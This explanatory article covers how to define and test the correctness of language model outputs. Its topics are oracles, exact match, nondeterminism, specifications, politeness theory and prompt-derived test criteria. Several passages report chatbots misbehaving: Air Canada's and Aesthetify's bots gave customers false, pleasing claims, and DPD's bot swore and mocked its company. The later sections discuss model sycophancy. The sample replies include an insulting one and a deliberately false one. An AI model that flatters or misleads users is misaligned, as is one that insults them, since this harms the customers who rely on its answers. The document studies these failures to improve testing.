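# Defining and testing correctness in language model outputs when facts, politeness and format all matter

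## What does it mean for a language model's output to be correct?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a passage of text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use LLMs directly in chat assistants, and developers build them into larger systems that answer customers, sort messages or fill in database records. Whether an output is correct depends on what the use requires. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) examines the checks in five popular open-source testing tools. Some look for particular facts and for invented ones, some assess whether the writing is concise or sensitive, and others test whether the output follows a set structure such as JSON, a text format that organises data into named fields and lists.

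Ordinary software is often easier to test than a language model. Someone testing a tax calculator with an income of 40,000 can work out by hand the one figure it should return, then compare that with the figure it actually returns.

### Why one expected string is not enough

For text, the same comparison is called exact match. The tester stores a reference answer, and an output passes only if it is the same string. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this fails because natural language outputs are open-ended, and one input can have several valid ones.

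*MAR* (2025) studies a system in which several model instances debate an answer. When asked what kind of magazines *Woman's Era* and *Naj* are, the system answered "women's interest magazines" in all five trials. Exact match marked all five answers wrong because the reference answer was "fortnightly women interest magazine". *MAR* treats "fortnightly" as inessential, but a stricter examiner might not. The reference answer doesn't settle this, because it gives one acceptable answer without indicating which parts are necessary.

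*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) categorizes correct answers that don't match the reference answer. Some express the same meaning in different words, or give a full sentence where the reference is only "1995". Others are more or less specific than the reference, or name a valid item missing from the reference list. Sometimes the reference itself is wrong.

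Matching rules can reject many correct answers. *StudyBench* (2026) graded 6,720 attempts at textbook problems, first with matching rules and then with a language model that checked everything the rules had rejected. The rules accepted 739 answers. The model accepted another 1,753, including rearranged equations and numbers within tolerance. If the model's decisions were right, the rules had recognised only about 30% of the correct answers. *Less Is More* (2026) found a similar gap without relying on a second model's judgment, because it tested queries for searching program code, which could be run to check their results. For one model, 26.7% of the queries matched the expected text, but 43.3% returned the expected result.

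A looser comparison gives credit to some wrong answers. ROUGE scores measure how much wording an output shares with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of "23 episodes" where the right answer is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the wrong answer earns credit. ROUGE also gives no credit to "elevation" when the reference is "relief", although both name something that a topographic map shows.

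Even with a complete list of acceptable wordings, a tester would face outputs that change from run to run. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the system always takes the most likely token, but the output often still varies between runs. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks under settings that should have removed all chance. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and none of the models reliably repeated its text.

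Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. In the lab's experiment, as tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts, 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. After the lab made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

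That repair reduces speed by about 34% on average in the version that LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes, and it requires control over the software that runs the model. Customers of a commercial model may have much less control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, for example, that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. Repeatable output is also not necessarily correct, since a system can give the same wrong answer 1,000 times.

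### Specifications and the oracle problem

If no single string is the right answer, the tester has to start from what people need from the output. A requirement is a condition that an output must or should meet in a given use. A system's specification is its full set of requirements, with their order of priority where they conflict.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things that a specification has to provide. A statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to verify a result. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0" the two coincide, because anyone can check a proposed value of x by substituting it into the equation. For a radio they differ, because the circuit diagram describes what to build, while the expected voltages at various points let a technician check the finished set.

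Prompts in everyday language are often weak on both counts. Stoica and colleagues imagine a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. She means the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the system gives her the flight time between the two European cities. The flight time may be accurate, but it doesn't answer her question. They also cite a real failure, in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund and the airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had promised. Stoica and colleagues suggest writing the policies down in a form that a system can check answers against.

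Such verification also needs a property and a test oracle. A property is a requirement made concrete enough to check whether a single output meets it. For example, "the reply gives the return period as 30 days" is a property, but "be accurate about returns" is too vague to be one. A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output passes. The term dates from the computer scientist William Howden's work in 1978. In a 1981 passage that the software testing site DevelopSense reproduces, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which might consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements.

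Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the idea a mathematical form. An oracle D is a function that takes a record of a test, a, and returns true or false. It may be a partial function, with no verdict for some tests. They compare D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always returns the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is right:

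D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is complete if it accepts everything that is right:

G(a) ⇒ D(a)

Exact match against a good reference is nearly sound, since it rarely accepts a wrong output, but far from complete, since it rejects many correct ones. The same is true of the matching rules in *StudyBench*. A pass mark for shared words can make both errors, as the episodes and the map show.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a system's desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and it is much older than language models. Barr and colleagues discuss programs that people write because nobody knows the answer yet, which leaves a tester with nothing to compare the output with. They collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, 317 of which concerned oracles based on a formal specification of the system. Where neither a formal specification nor any other automatic source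 is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and norms. Much of what users want from a language model needs this kind of human judgement, because qualities such as courtesy in a refusal are rarely formally specified.

### From goal to property to oracle

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) offers a scheme for turning a broad aim into a check. The tester states a goal, breaks it into properties, and then chooses an oracle for those properties. The 2026 journal version applies the scheme to a system that classifies issue reports, which are messages from a software project's users describing faults or requesting features.

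The system has to label each report BUG, FEATURE, INVALID or DUPLICATE. A conventional function first searches for an earlier report of the same issue. If it finds one, it returns that report's ID and the system labels the new report DUPLICATE. Otherwise a language model chooses among the other three labels.

| Goal | Properties | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Valid decision | The output has exactly one label; the label is one of the four; the output has nothing besides the label | Read one output and confirm all three |
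| Agreement with the duplicate search | If the search returns a number, the label is DUPLICATE and the output repeats the number; if it returns nothing, the label is not DUPLICATE; any number in the output comes from the search | Compare one output with the result of the search |
| Consistent behaviour | The label stays the same when the system runs again, when the report has slightly different wording, and when only its spacing or line breaks change | Compare the labels from several runs |

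The third goal applies to the system rather than to any single output, so its test oracle has to compare outputs from repeated runs, and the tester has to decide how much disagreement to allow.

Writing out the properties also reveals problems that are not apparent from the goals. Read literally, two of the properties conflict, because the output must contain only the label but must also repeat a number for a duplicate. The developer could exempt duplicates from the label-only rule or put the number in a separate field. A more serious problem is that none of the checks in the table compares the label with the content of the report, so a system that answered BUG to every report without a known duplicate would pass them all. To catch it, the tester would need to add a property requiring the label to fit the report, and an oracle to test it, such as a set of reports that the project's maintainers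 had already labelled.

Dobslaw and colleagues also divide properties into functional and non-functional ones, as testers do for ordinary software. Functional properties concern whether the system meets its requirements, and include correctness, reliability and consistency. Non-functional properties include safety, security, speed and efficiency. Non-functional properties cover more for language models, because safety may also depend on the text's tone, its compliance with social norms and its psychological effect on the user.

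"Correctness" in that list is used narrowly, to mean roughly that the content is right. In the wider sense, an output is correct when it meets its specification, so tone is part of correctness if the specification covers it. The division into functional and non-functional classifies faults by kind, not by severity.

### Rules, references and judges

Oracles for single outputs come in three main kinds. One is a deterministic rule, which is code that always gives the same verdict on the same output, such as a check that a text is valid JSON. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as strengths of such code, and a tendency to reject valid variations as a weakness.

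A comparison with a reference checks the output against an answer someone prepared in advance. The check can be as strict as requiring an exact match or as loose as counting shared words.

A judgement comes from a person or an LLM judge, a language model that a tester prompts to grade another model's output. Either can assess qualities, such as tone, that are hard to check with code, but both cost more than a rule and may give different verdicts on the same output.

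An LLM judge typically receives the question, the output and a criterion or reference answer, and returns a score or verdict, sometimes with reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one to match answers, so if the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the judge can accept "the FBI" or "F.B.I." without a rule for each form. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores from string-based measures moved by up to 88 points out of 100 for the same outputs, depending on the prompt and the measure's settings. A small judge model trained by the system's developers gave steadier results when the settings did not suit the task, but had little advantage over a well-configured string measure.

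A judge's verdicts can also vary between runs. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that the verdicts of one judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

### Four replies about a pair of headphones

For example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days, without exceptions, and a customer asks whether she can return headphones she bought 40 days ago. The shop's software prompts a language model for a JSON object with three fields: `returnable`, which is true or false; `limit_days`, a number; and `message`, the text the customer will read. Four possible replies follow.

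Reply A is polite and right, and it is valid JSON:

```json
{
  "returnable": false,
  "limit_days": 30,
  "message": "Thank you for asking, but I'm afraid we can't take the headphones back, because our return period is 30 days and you bought them 40 days ago."
}
```

Reply B is rude and right, and it is valid JSON:

```json
{
  "returnable": false,
  "limit_days": 30,
  "message": "No. You had 30 days and you took 40, so stop wasting our time and learn to read a receipt."
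}
```

Reply C is polite and wrong, and it is valid JSON:

```json
{
  "returnable": true,
  "limit_days": 60,
  "message": "Thank you for asking! Our return period is 60 days, so we will gladly take the headphones back."
}
```

Reply D is polite and right, but it is a plain sentence instead of JSON:

```text
Thank you for asking, but I'm afraid we can't take the headphones back, because our return period is 30 days and you bought them 40 days ago.
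```

D has the same wording as the message in A, so the two differ only in format. A program that tries to parse each reply as JSON will fail only on D. Comparing the first two fields with the values false and 30 will single out C, but this check cannot run on D, which has no fields. A and B have the same values in both fields, and telling them apart requires judging their tone. The shop's specification determines which of these differences makes a reply incorrect, and so far it contains a return policy and a list of fields but no requirement about politeness.

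## When is a rude answer valid and a polite answer wrong?

Each of the four replies about the headphones is acceptable in some uses and unacceptable in others. Suppose the shop uses its language model in four places. A returns program reads only the `returnable` field to decide whether to issue a postage label. A customer chat window needs replies that are true and courteous. A comedy character on the shop's social media account has to insult people and still get the facts right. An exercise for new staff needs a courteous reply with a mistake about the return policy, which the trainees then correct. People read plain text in the last three, so if a reply is JSON, the software shows only its `message`.

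| Use | Requirement | A: polite, right, JSON | B: rude, right, JSON | C: polite, wrong, JSON | D: polite, right, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns program | JSON with the right value in `returnable` | Pass | Pass | Fail: wrong value | Fail: no field to read |
| Chat window | True and courteous text | Pass | Fail: rude | Fail: false | Pass |
| Comedy character | True and insulting text | Fail: polite | Pass | Fail: polite and false | Fail: polite |
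| Staff exercise | Courteous text with a mistake about the policy | Fail: no mistake | Fail: rude, no mistake | Pass | Fail: no mistake |

B is as good as A for the returns program, because the program never reads the insult in `message`. This is true only if nobody else reads it either. If the shop later copies `message` into an email to the customer, B fails for this new use.

C is still false in the staff exercise, since the shop's return period is 30 days. But the exercise requires a false statement, and its designer has to know the true period to confirm that C contains the intended mistake. Whether an output has to be true depends on its use. This also applies to less artificial tasks, such as translating a politician's false claim, where a faithful translation should also be false.

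### Correctness as truth

Someone might object that this stretches the word "correct", since people usually use it to mean "true", and rudeness seems to be a different kind of fault. On this view A, B and D are correct, C is incorrect, and manner is graded separately. This has the practical advantage that a pleasant tone can't make up for false content.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, supports judging politeness and correctness separately. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare, and should "kindly do so within 90 days" of the ticket's issue. This was courteous but false, because the airline did not accept applications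 after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's reply explained. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused the discount, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 Canadian dollars.

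To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline was negligent, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. None of these conditions concerns tone, and the chatbot's courtesy did not help the airline's defence. The case is weaker evidence about language models because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was.

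Truth is too narrow a test for many outputs. A poem or a suggested product name is neither true nor false, but it can still be what the user needed or fail completely. Reply D is true, but it stops the returns program. The tester can't decide whether D passes from its truth alone, though someone who equates correctness with truth could reasonably call it "correct but unusable".

### Correctness as conformance to stated requirements

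On a wider view, an output is correct if it meets its specification, including any requirements about tone or format. This view yields every verdict in the table, including the pass for C, and lets the shop and its testers agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

A specification can be incomplete or mistaken. The shop's first specification did not require politeness, so B met it in full. If its writer had also typed 60 days instead of 30, C would have conformed and A would have failed.

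A German case from 2026 depended partly on a question that Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had not prepared for. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the full judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the chatbot answered yes, praised their expertise and asked whether the user would like an appointment. In two further answers it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

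Aesthetify told the court that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web texts and FAQs, which contained no false statements about the directors' qualifications. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the company had no reason to prepare for these questions, and that consumers know such systems make mistakes.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments on 12 May 2026. The judges treated the chatbot as a technical means of communication under the company's control. They noted that after the association complained, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a prompt instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. They added that even under the more lenient test Aesthetify wanted, the company should have foreseen the question before launch, because people considering cosmetic procedures obviously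 care about a doctor's qualifications. The court ordered the company to stop making the three claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court allowed an appeal, so the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the German and Canadian decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbot statements as to static content.

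Aesthetify added its instruction about specialist titles only after the complaint. A tester who checked the chatbot only against the earlier instructions might have found nothing wrong. Accurate source texts did not guarantee correct answers either, because the chatbot made claims that appeared in none of them.

### Correctness as fitness for purpose

If requirements can be wrong, there must be some standard to judge them by. One possible standard is the user's purpose, so an output is correct when it does what the user needs. The customer wants to know whether the shop will take her headphones back. C fails her even if it matches the 60 days in the specification, because the shop's staff will refuse the return.

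The reply a user would most like to receive may not serve the purpose of her question. Of the four replies, she would most like to receive C, but only until she tries to return the headphones. Moffatt also received welcome news from the chatbot and bought two full-price tickets because of it.

It is harder to say whose purpose counts. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD tried to find a missing parcel through its chatbot and got no help. He then asked it to write a poem criticising the company, and later to swear, and it did both, according to the University of Sydney (2026). IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears And Calls Company 'Worst Delivery Firm'* quotes the poem, which described a chatbot that was "useless at providing help" and could not track parcels. Fortune (2024) reports that the chatbot answered the request to swear with "Fuck yeah! I'll do my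 best to be as helpful as possible", then promised to swear if that helped. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of its chat service.

The customer got the poem and the swearing he had asked for, and the poem's complaint matched his own experience. For DPD the same outputs were failures, because its customer service chatbot was not meant to ridicule the company. The chatbot had also failed before it swore, when it gave the customer no help with his parcel, and removing the bad language would not have fixed that. Reply B is a plainer case of rudeness, since the headphones customer did nothing to invite an insult. Nobody had provoked Aesthetify's chatbot, and the judges in Hamm left open whether a company is also liable for false answers that a user provokes with loaded questions.

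Purposes are also hard to test directly. Dobslaw and colleagues observe that developers of systems built on language models often start with only a vague idea of what to test, especially in complex fields such as medicine. The developers refine the system and its tests together as they see its outputs, and may need specialists to judge whether those outputs are valid.

Conformance and fitness are compatible if they are used at different stages. The shop considers what its customers and staff need when it writes the specification, and revises it when a conforming output turns out to be harmful or useless. A tester checks outputs against the current version. An output can therefore be correct by the specification and still reveal a fault in it, as B did when the shop had said nothing about tone. If the company's purposes conflict with the customer's, the shop also has to specify which takes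 priority.

### How courtesy can change the meaning

Chat responses are required to be true and courteous as if these were independent conditions, but the two affect each other in conversation, partly because people understand more than the literal words.

The philosopher Paul Grice described this in terms of a cooperative principle, under which each person contributes what the conversation requires at that point. He divided the principle into maxims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out in four categories:

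- **Quantity:** give as much information as is required, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to make your contribution true. In practice, don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear.

Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a maxim that people normally observe, but placed it outside his categories of conversational maxims. The conversational maxims can conflict, as when a speaker has to choose between giving too little information and saying something without enough evidence.

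Listeners assume that a speaker is following Grice's maxims and draw conclusions from that. In one of his examples, a driver says she is low on petrol and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. She will take him to mean that it is open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

The same kind of inference can make a polite phrase misleading. Suppose the shop makes no exceptions to its 30-day return period, but its chatbot softens a refusal to "Our return period is normally 30 days." A customer will reasonably conclude that the shop sometimes makes exceptions, since "normally" would otherwise have no purpose. A check that looked only for "30 days" would pass this reply even though it misleads the customer.

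Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's work on politeness helps explain why speakers soften what they say. Their central idea is face, roughly a person's public self-image, which criticism and refusals can threaten. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) summarises Brown and Levinson's two kinds of strategy. Positive politeness affirms the listener, for example with a compliment, while negative politeness uses hedging and indirectness to impose less on them. The "I'm afraid" in reply A softens the refusal without changing the facts. "Normally" also softens it, but changes what the customer will believe about the policy.

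### When kindness favours a vague or false statement

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of the conflict between informing people and being kind to them. In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann thinks it deserves some number of hearts from 0 to 3, and Bob has no idea of its quality. In the simpler part of the model, the speaker weighs two goals. The utility of saying w about a poem that deserves s hearts is

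U(w; s; φ) = φ · ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V | w] − C(w)

P(s | w) is the probability Bob assigns to the true number of hearts after hearing w, so the first term is higher when Ann's words lead him towards the truth. E[V | w] is the number of hearts he then expects the poem to deserve, which represents how good the words make him feel. The weight φ runs from 0, where only kindness matters, to 1, where only information matters. C(w) is a penalty for longer phrases. Ann usually chooses a phrase with high utility, but not always the one with the highest.

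Suppose the poem deserves 0 hearts. The probabilities and expected hearts in the next table are illustrative, not measurements from the study, and the calculation leaves out any penalty for length.

| Ann's words | Probability Bob gives to 0 hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Utility at φ = 0.8 | Utility at φ = 0.4 | Utility at φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | **−0.14** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
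| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.30 | 1.1 | −0.74 | **0.18** | 0.64 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.01 | 2.9 | −3.10 | −0.10 | **1.40** |

The blunt truth has the highest utility when information matters most, and a white lie does when kindness matters most. In between, Ann does best with a true but vague statement, because it hurts Bob less than "terrible" and misleads him less than "amazing". If the poem deserved 3 hearts, there would be no conflict, because "It was amazing" would be both the most informative and the kindest thing to say.

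People also say that a terrible poem "wasn't terrible", which is literally false. To account for this, Yoon and colleagues added a third goal, self-presentation. Ann wants Bob to believe that she cares about both honesty and kindness, even when she can't fully satisfy both. Calling the poem terrible suggests that she is honest but unkind, and calling it amazing may make Bob suspect that she is only being nice. "It wasn't terrible" is vague and only faint praise, so it suggests that she cares about both.

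The researchers tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios, which combined four ratings of the work with three goals for the speaker (to be informative, to be kind, or both). They chose what the speaker would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As the researchers had predicted, when the work was bad, participants chose "wasn't" more often for speakers with both goals than for speakers with only one.

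The evidence for the third goal is less obvious from the overall fit, since the full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices and a version without the kindness term explained 96%. But the full model did at least 50,000 times better on a measure that penalises unnecessary flexibility, and only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the work deserved 0 hearts.

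Zhao and Hawkins gave these scenarios to several language models and found that larger ones, like people, could choose "wasn't terrible" for the worst work when the prompt set both goals. When the prompt asked only for informative feedback on poor work, models sometimes kept the softened wording where people tended to choose "was bad". With no stated goal, the balance between the two goals varied by model. GPT-4o's choices were almost the same as when it was told to be informative (correlation 0.99), whereas Llama 3.3 70B's were closest to its choices under both goals (0.80). A developer who doesn't specify the balance may therefore get a different one after changing models.

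Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the three-goal model to answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI systems. When the prompt described an assistant that wants to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the estimated weight on information fell and the weight on self-presentation rose. Instructions about goals also shifted the models' choices more sharply than people's. The researchers see the pattern as a possible sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of truth, but they had not yet tried the method on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

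The conflict is sharper in the multiple-choice task than it often is in practice, because all eight available phrases are assessments of the work, and a speaker can be kinder only by changing the assessment. A shop can thank the customer, express regret and still state the 30-day limit exactly, as reply A does. But "be courteous" and "make the customer feel good" are different requirements. Reply A satisfies the first, while a shop that asked for the second would give the model a reason to produce reply C.

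## How is "be polite and accurate" turned into requirements that a test can check?

Suppose the manager of the headphones shop asks for replies that are "polite and accurate". Those words are too vague for a tester to check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) breaks down a similar request for a support chatbot that answers from a set of documents. "Helpful" might mean that the chatbot responds within five seconds, suggests a next step and avoids jargon. "Accurate" might mean that the documents support every factual claim, that dates and numbers match the documents, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient.

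### Who relies on the reply

The properties to test depend on who uses the output. Suppose the shop now sends the same JSON reply to several places. The customer reads `message` and decides whether to return the headphones. The returns program reads `returnable` and issues a postage label if the value is true. Staff at the returns desk see `limit_days` next to the order if the customer complains. The shop's owners may never read the reply, but they may have to pay for a false promise, as Air Canada did.

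This list helps the developer see where mistakes cause harm. An error in `returnable` sends out a free label for headphones that the staff will refuse, while an error in `limit_days` leads staff to argue with a customer using the wrong figure. If nobody read a field, the developer could remove it instead of testing it.

### Splitting the wish into properties

The developer can now write properties for each reader, with one output that passes and one that fails. The examples are about the headphones bought 40 days ago, except where the purchase date is missing.

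| Property | Type | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply is a JSON object with the three fields | Hard | Reply A | Reply D |
| `returnable` is true up to day 30 and false after it | Hard | false | true |
| `limit_days` is 30 | Hard | 30 | 60 |
| If the purchase date is missing, `returnable` is null and `message` asks for the date | Hard | null, with "When did you buy the headphones?" | false, with "I'm afraid it's too late." |
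| `message` gives no period other than 30 days and suggests no exceptions | Hard | "Our return period is 30 days." | "Our return period is normally 30 days." |
| `message` agrees with `returnable` | Hard | false, with "We can't take them back." | false, with "We'll gladly take them back." |
| `message` contains no insult, mockery or blame | Hard | "You bought them 40 days ago." | "Learn to read a receipt." |
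| A refusal includes thanks or regret | Soft | "I'm afraid we can't take them back." | "We can't take them back." |

The examples also test the checks. If a check accepts "normally 30 days", it needs fixing before it grades real replies. Reply C is less useful here because even a crude check would catch its obviously wrong 60 days. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a similar standard for the company's own rules. A reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden, even if some cases remain a matter of judgement.

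The row about the missing date defines abstention, which means declining to answer or saying the answer is not known. The shop's original format left no way to abstain, because `returnable` had to be true or false. If a customer had not said when she bought the headphones, either value would be a guess. The developer therefore allows null, JSON's way of marking an absent value. The definition also has to exclude some replies that sound cautious. "Please ask our staff" is not an abstention if `returnable` is false, since the returns program will act on that value. And if the customer has already said 40 days, asking her for the date is a failure to answer.

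### Hard and soft requirements

RFC 2119, a 1997 guide to wording in internet standards, uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for requirements that someone may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. A hard requirement works like MUST, because a single violation is a failure. A soft requirement is slightly looser than SHOULD, since it tolerates occasional or partial violations even without a reason.

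*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) quotes a developer who said that with some criteria "you can be okay with failing", while others "must absolutely pass". The developer wanted to set a separate limit on errors for each criterion instead of one limit for all of them.

Politeness needs both hard and soft requirements. If the shop made thanks or regret a hard requirement, it would reject true and civil replies for being brief. If it made all of politeness soft and tolerated violations in 1% of replies, it could insult 100 of every 10,000 customers and still pass its own test. The table therefore lists the ban on insults as hard and the expression of regret as soft.

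The shop also needs an order of priority for requirements that conflict. Accuracy comes before softness, so the model must not write "normally" to make a refusal gentler. The format comes first even if the customer asks for a one-word answer, so the reply is a JSON object with "No." as its `message`. She can waive the expression of regret by asking the chatbot to be blunt, but she can't change the return period by insisting that it is 60 days.

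### What developers' prompts require

*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) covers requirements in a much larger set of applications. The dataset contains 2,087 prompt templates (instructions with gaps for data) from a public collection where developers share their prompts. It pairs them with 12,623 assertion criteria, about six per template, each describing a pass-or-fail check on the output.

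GPT-4o drafted a list of criteria for each template the developers had written, added any it had missed, and then removed those that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. When the researchers reviewed the lists for 200 templates, they added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2. The lists are therefore a good record of what the prompts require, though Vir and colleagues acknowledge that these may not capture everything the developers intended.

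GPT-4o sorted the criteria by a scheme that other researchers had based on what 51 developers wanted from model outputs:

- **Structured output:** for example, valid JSON with particular fields.
- **Multiple choice:** an answer from a fixed list.
- **Length:** a number of words, characters or items.
- **Semantic constraints:** terms to include or avoid, or a topic to stay on.
- **Style:** a consistent tone or persona.
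- **Preventing hallucination:** truthful content, and no actions that nobody requested.

Criteria for structured output were especially common and often appeared alongside criteria about following instructions or staying on topic. The shop's table has a similar mix, with politeness under style and the return period under truthful content.

Vir and colleagues also give examples of good and bad criteria for a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, in a professional tone. Checking that there are no more than five highlights is good because the prompt states the limit and a program can count them. Checking that the highlights are "specific" is bad because the word is vague. They reject a check for spelling mistakes because it isn't particular to the task, though a shop might still want one. Criteria taken only from the prompt also miss whatever the prompt's author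 forgot, such as Aesthetify's missing instruction about medical titles.

The researchers then tested how well models could write such lists in one step. Another model turned each criterion into a list of numbers, so that the researchers could measure how similar two criteria were in meaning. From these similarities they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the average similarity between each reference criterion and the closest generated one, so it falls if the model leaves one out. Precision is the average similarity between each generated criterion and the closest reference one, so it falls if the model adds irrelevant criteria. With a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.6, F1 is about 0.69.

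| Model | Average F1 | Criteria per template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 28.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B after training on the dataset | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B after training on the dataset | 0.82 | 6.3 |

One template was a request for help with a paper, with three numbered options for each new sentence and no other comments. The untrained Mistral model generated general criteria such as coherence, politeness and accuracy, and scored 0.34. After training, it generated checks for the three options and the absence of comments, and scored 0.80. The gain partly reflects imitation, because the same GPT-4o procedure produced both the training lists and the reference lists. The measure may also score some mistakes too highly, since "at most five highlights" and "at least five highlights" are worded similarly but set opposite limits.

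### When a better prompt makes one property worse

Once the shop has defined its properties, the developer will probably change the prompt to improve the results. Commey tested whether general advice to a model improves everything at once, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models run on a desktop computer. One suite of tests asked for data in strict JSON, another asked questions about supplied documents, and a third gave instructions such as how many sentences to write. Each suite had 30 cases, and a case passed only if the output met every check.

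The baseline was a simple prompt for each task. Adding a short reminder to follow instructions made little difference. The other changes were generic rules at the end of the user's prompt, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance that explicitly preserved the required format and sources. The table gives the number of passes out of 30.

| Model and suite | Baseline | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Guidance preserving format and sources |
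|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, JSON | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, JSON | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's JSON result from 4 to 22 but lowered its result on documents from 26 to 9. They raised Llama's result on documents slightly. Even with guidance to preserve the format and sources, both models scored below their baselines on documents.

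With 30 cases and one run per case, some of these differences could be chance. Qwen's fall on documents is unlikely to be, because the 95% confidence interval is 70% to 95% for the baseline and 17% to 48% with generic rules. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 is much weaker evidence, because its intervals overlap widely. The document checks looked only for citation marks, expected words and the right response to unanswerable questions, so an answer could state the right fact and still fail because it left out the citation.

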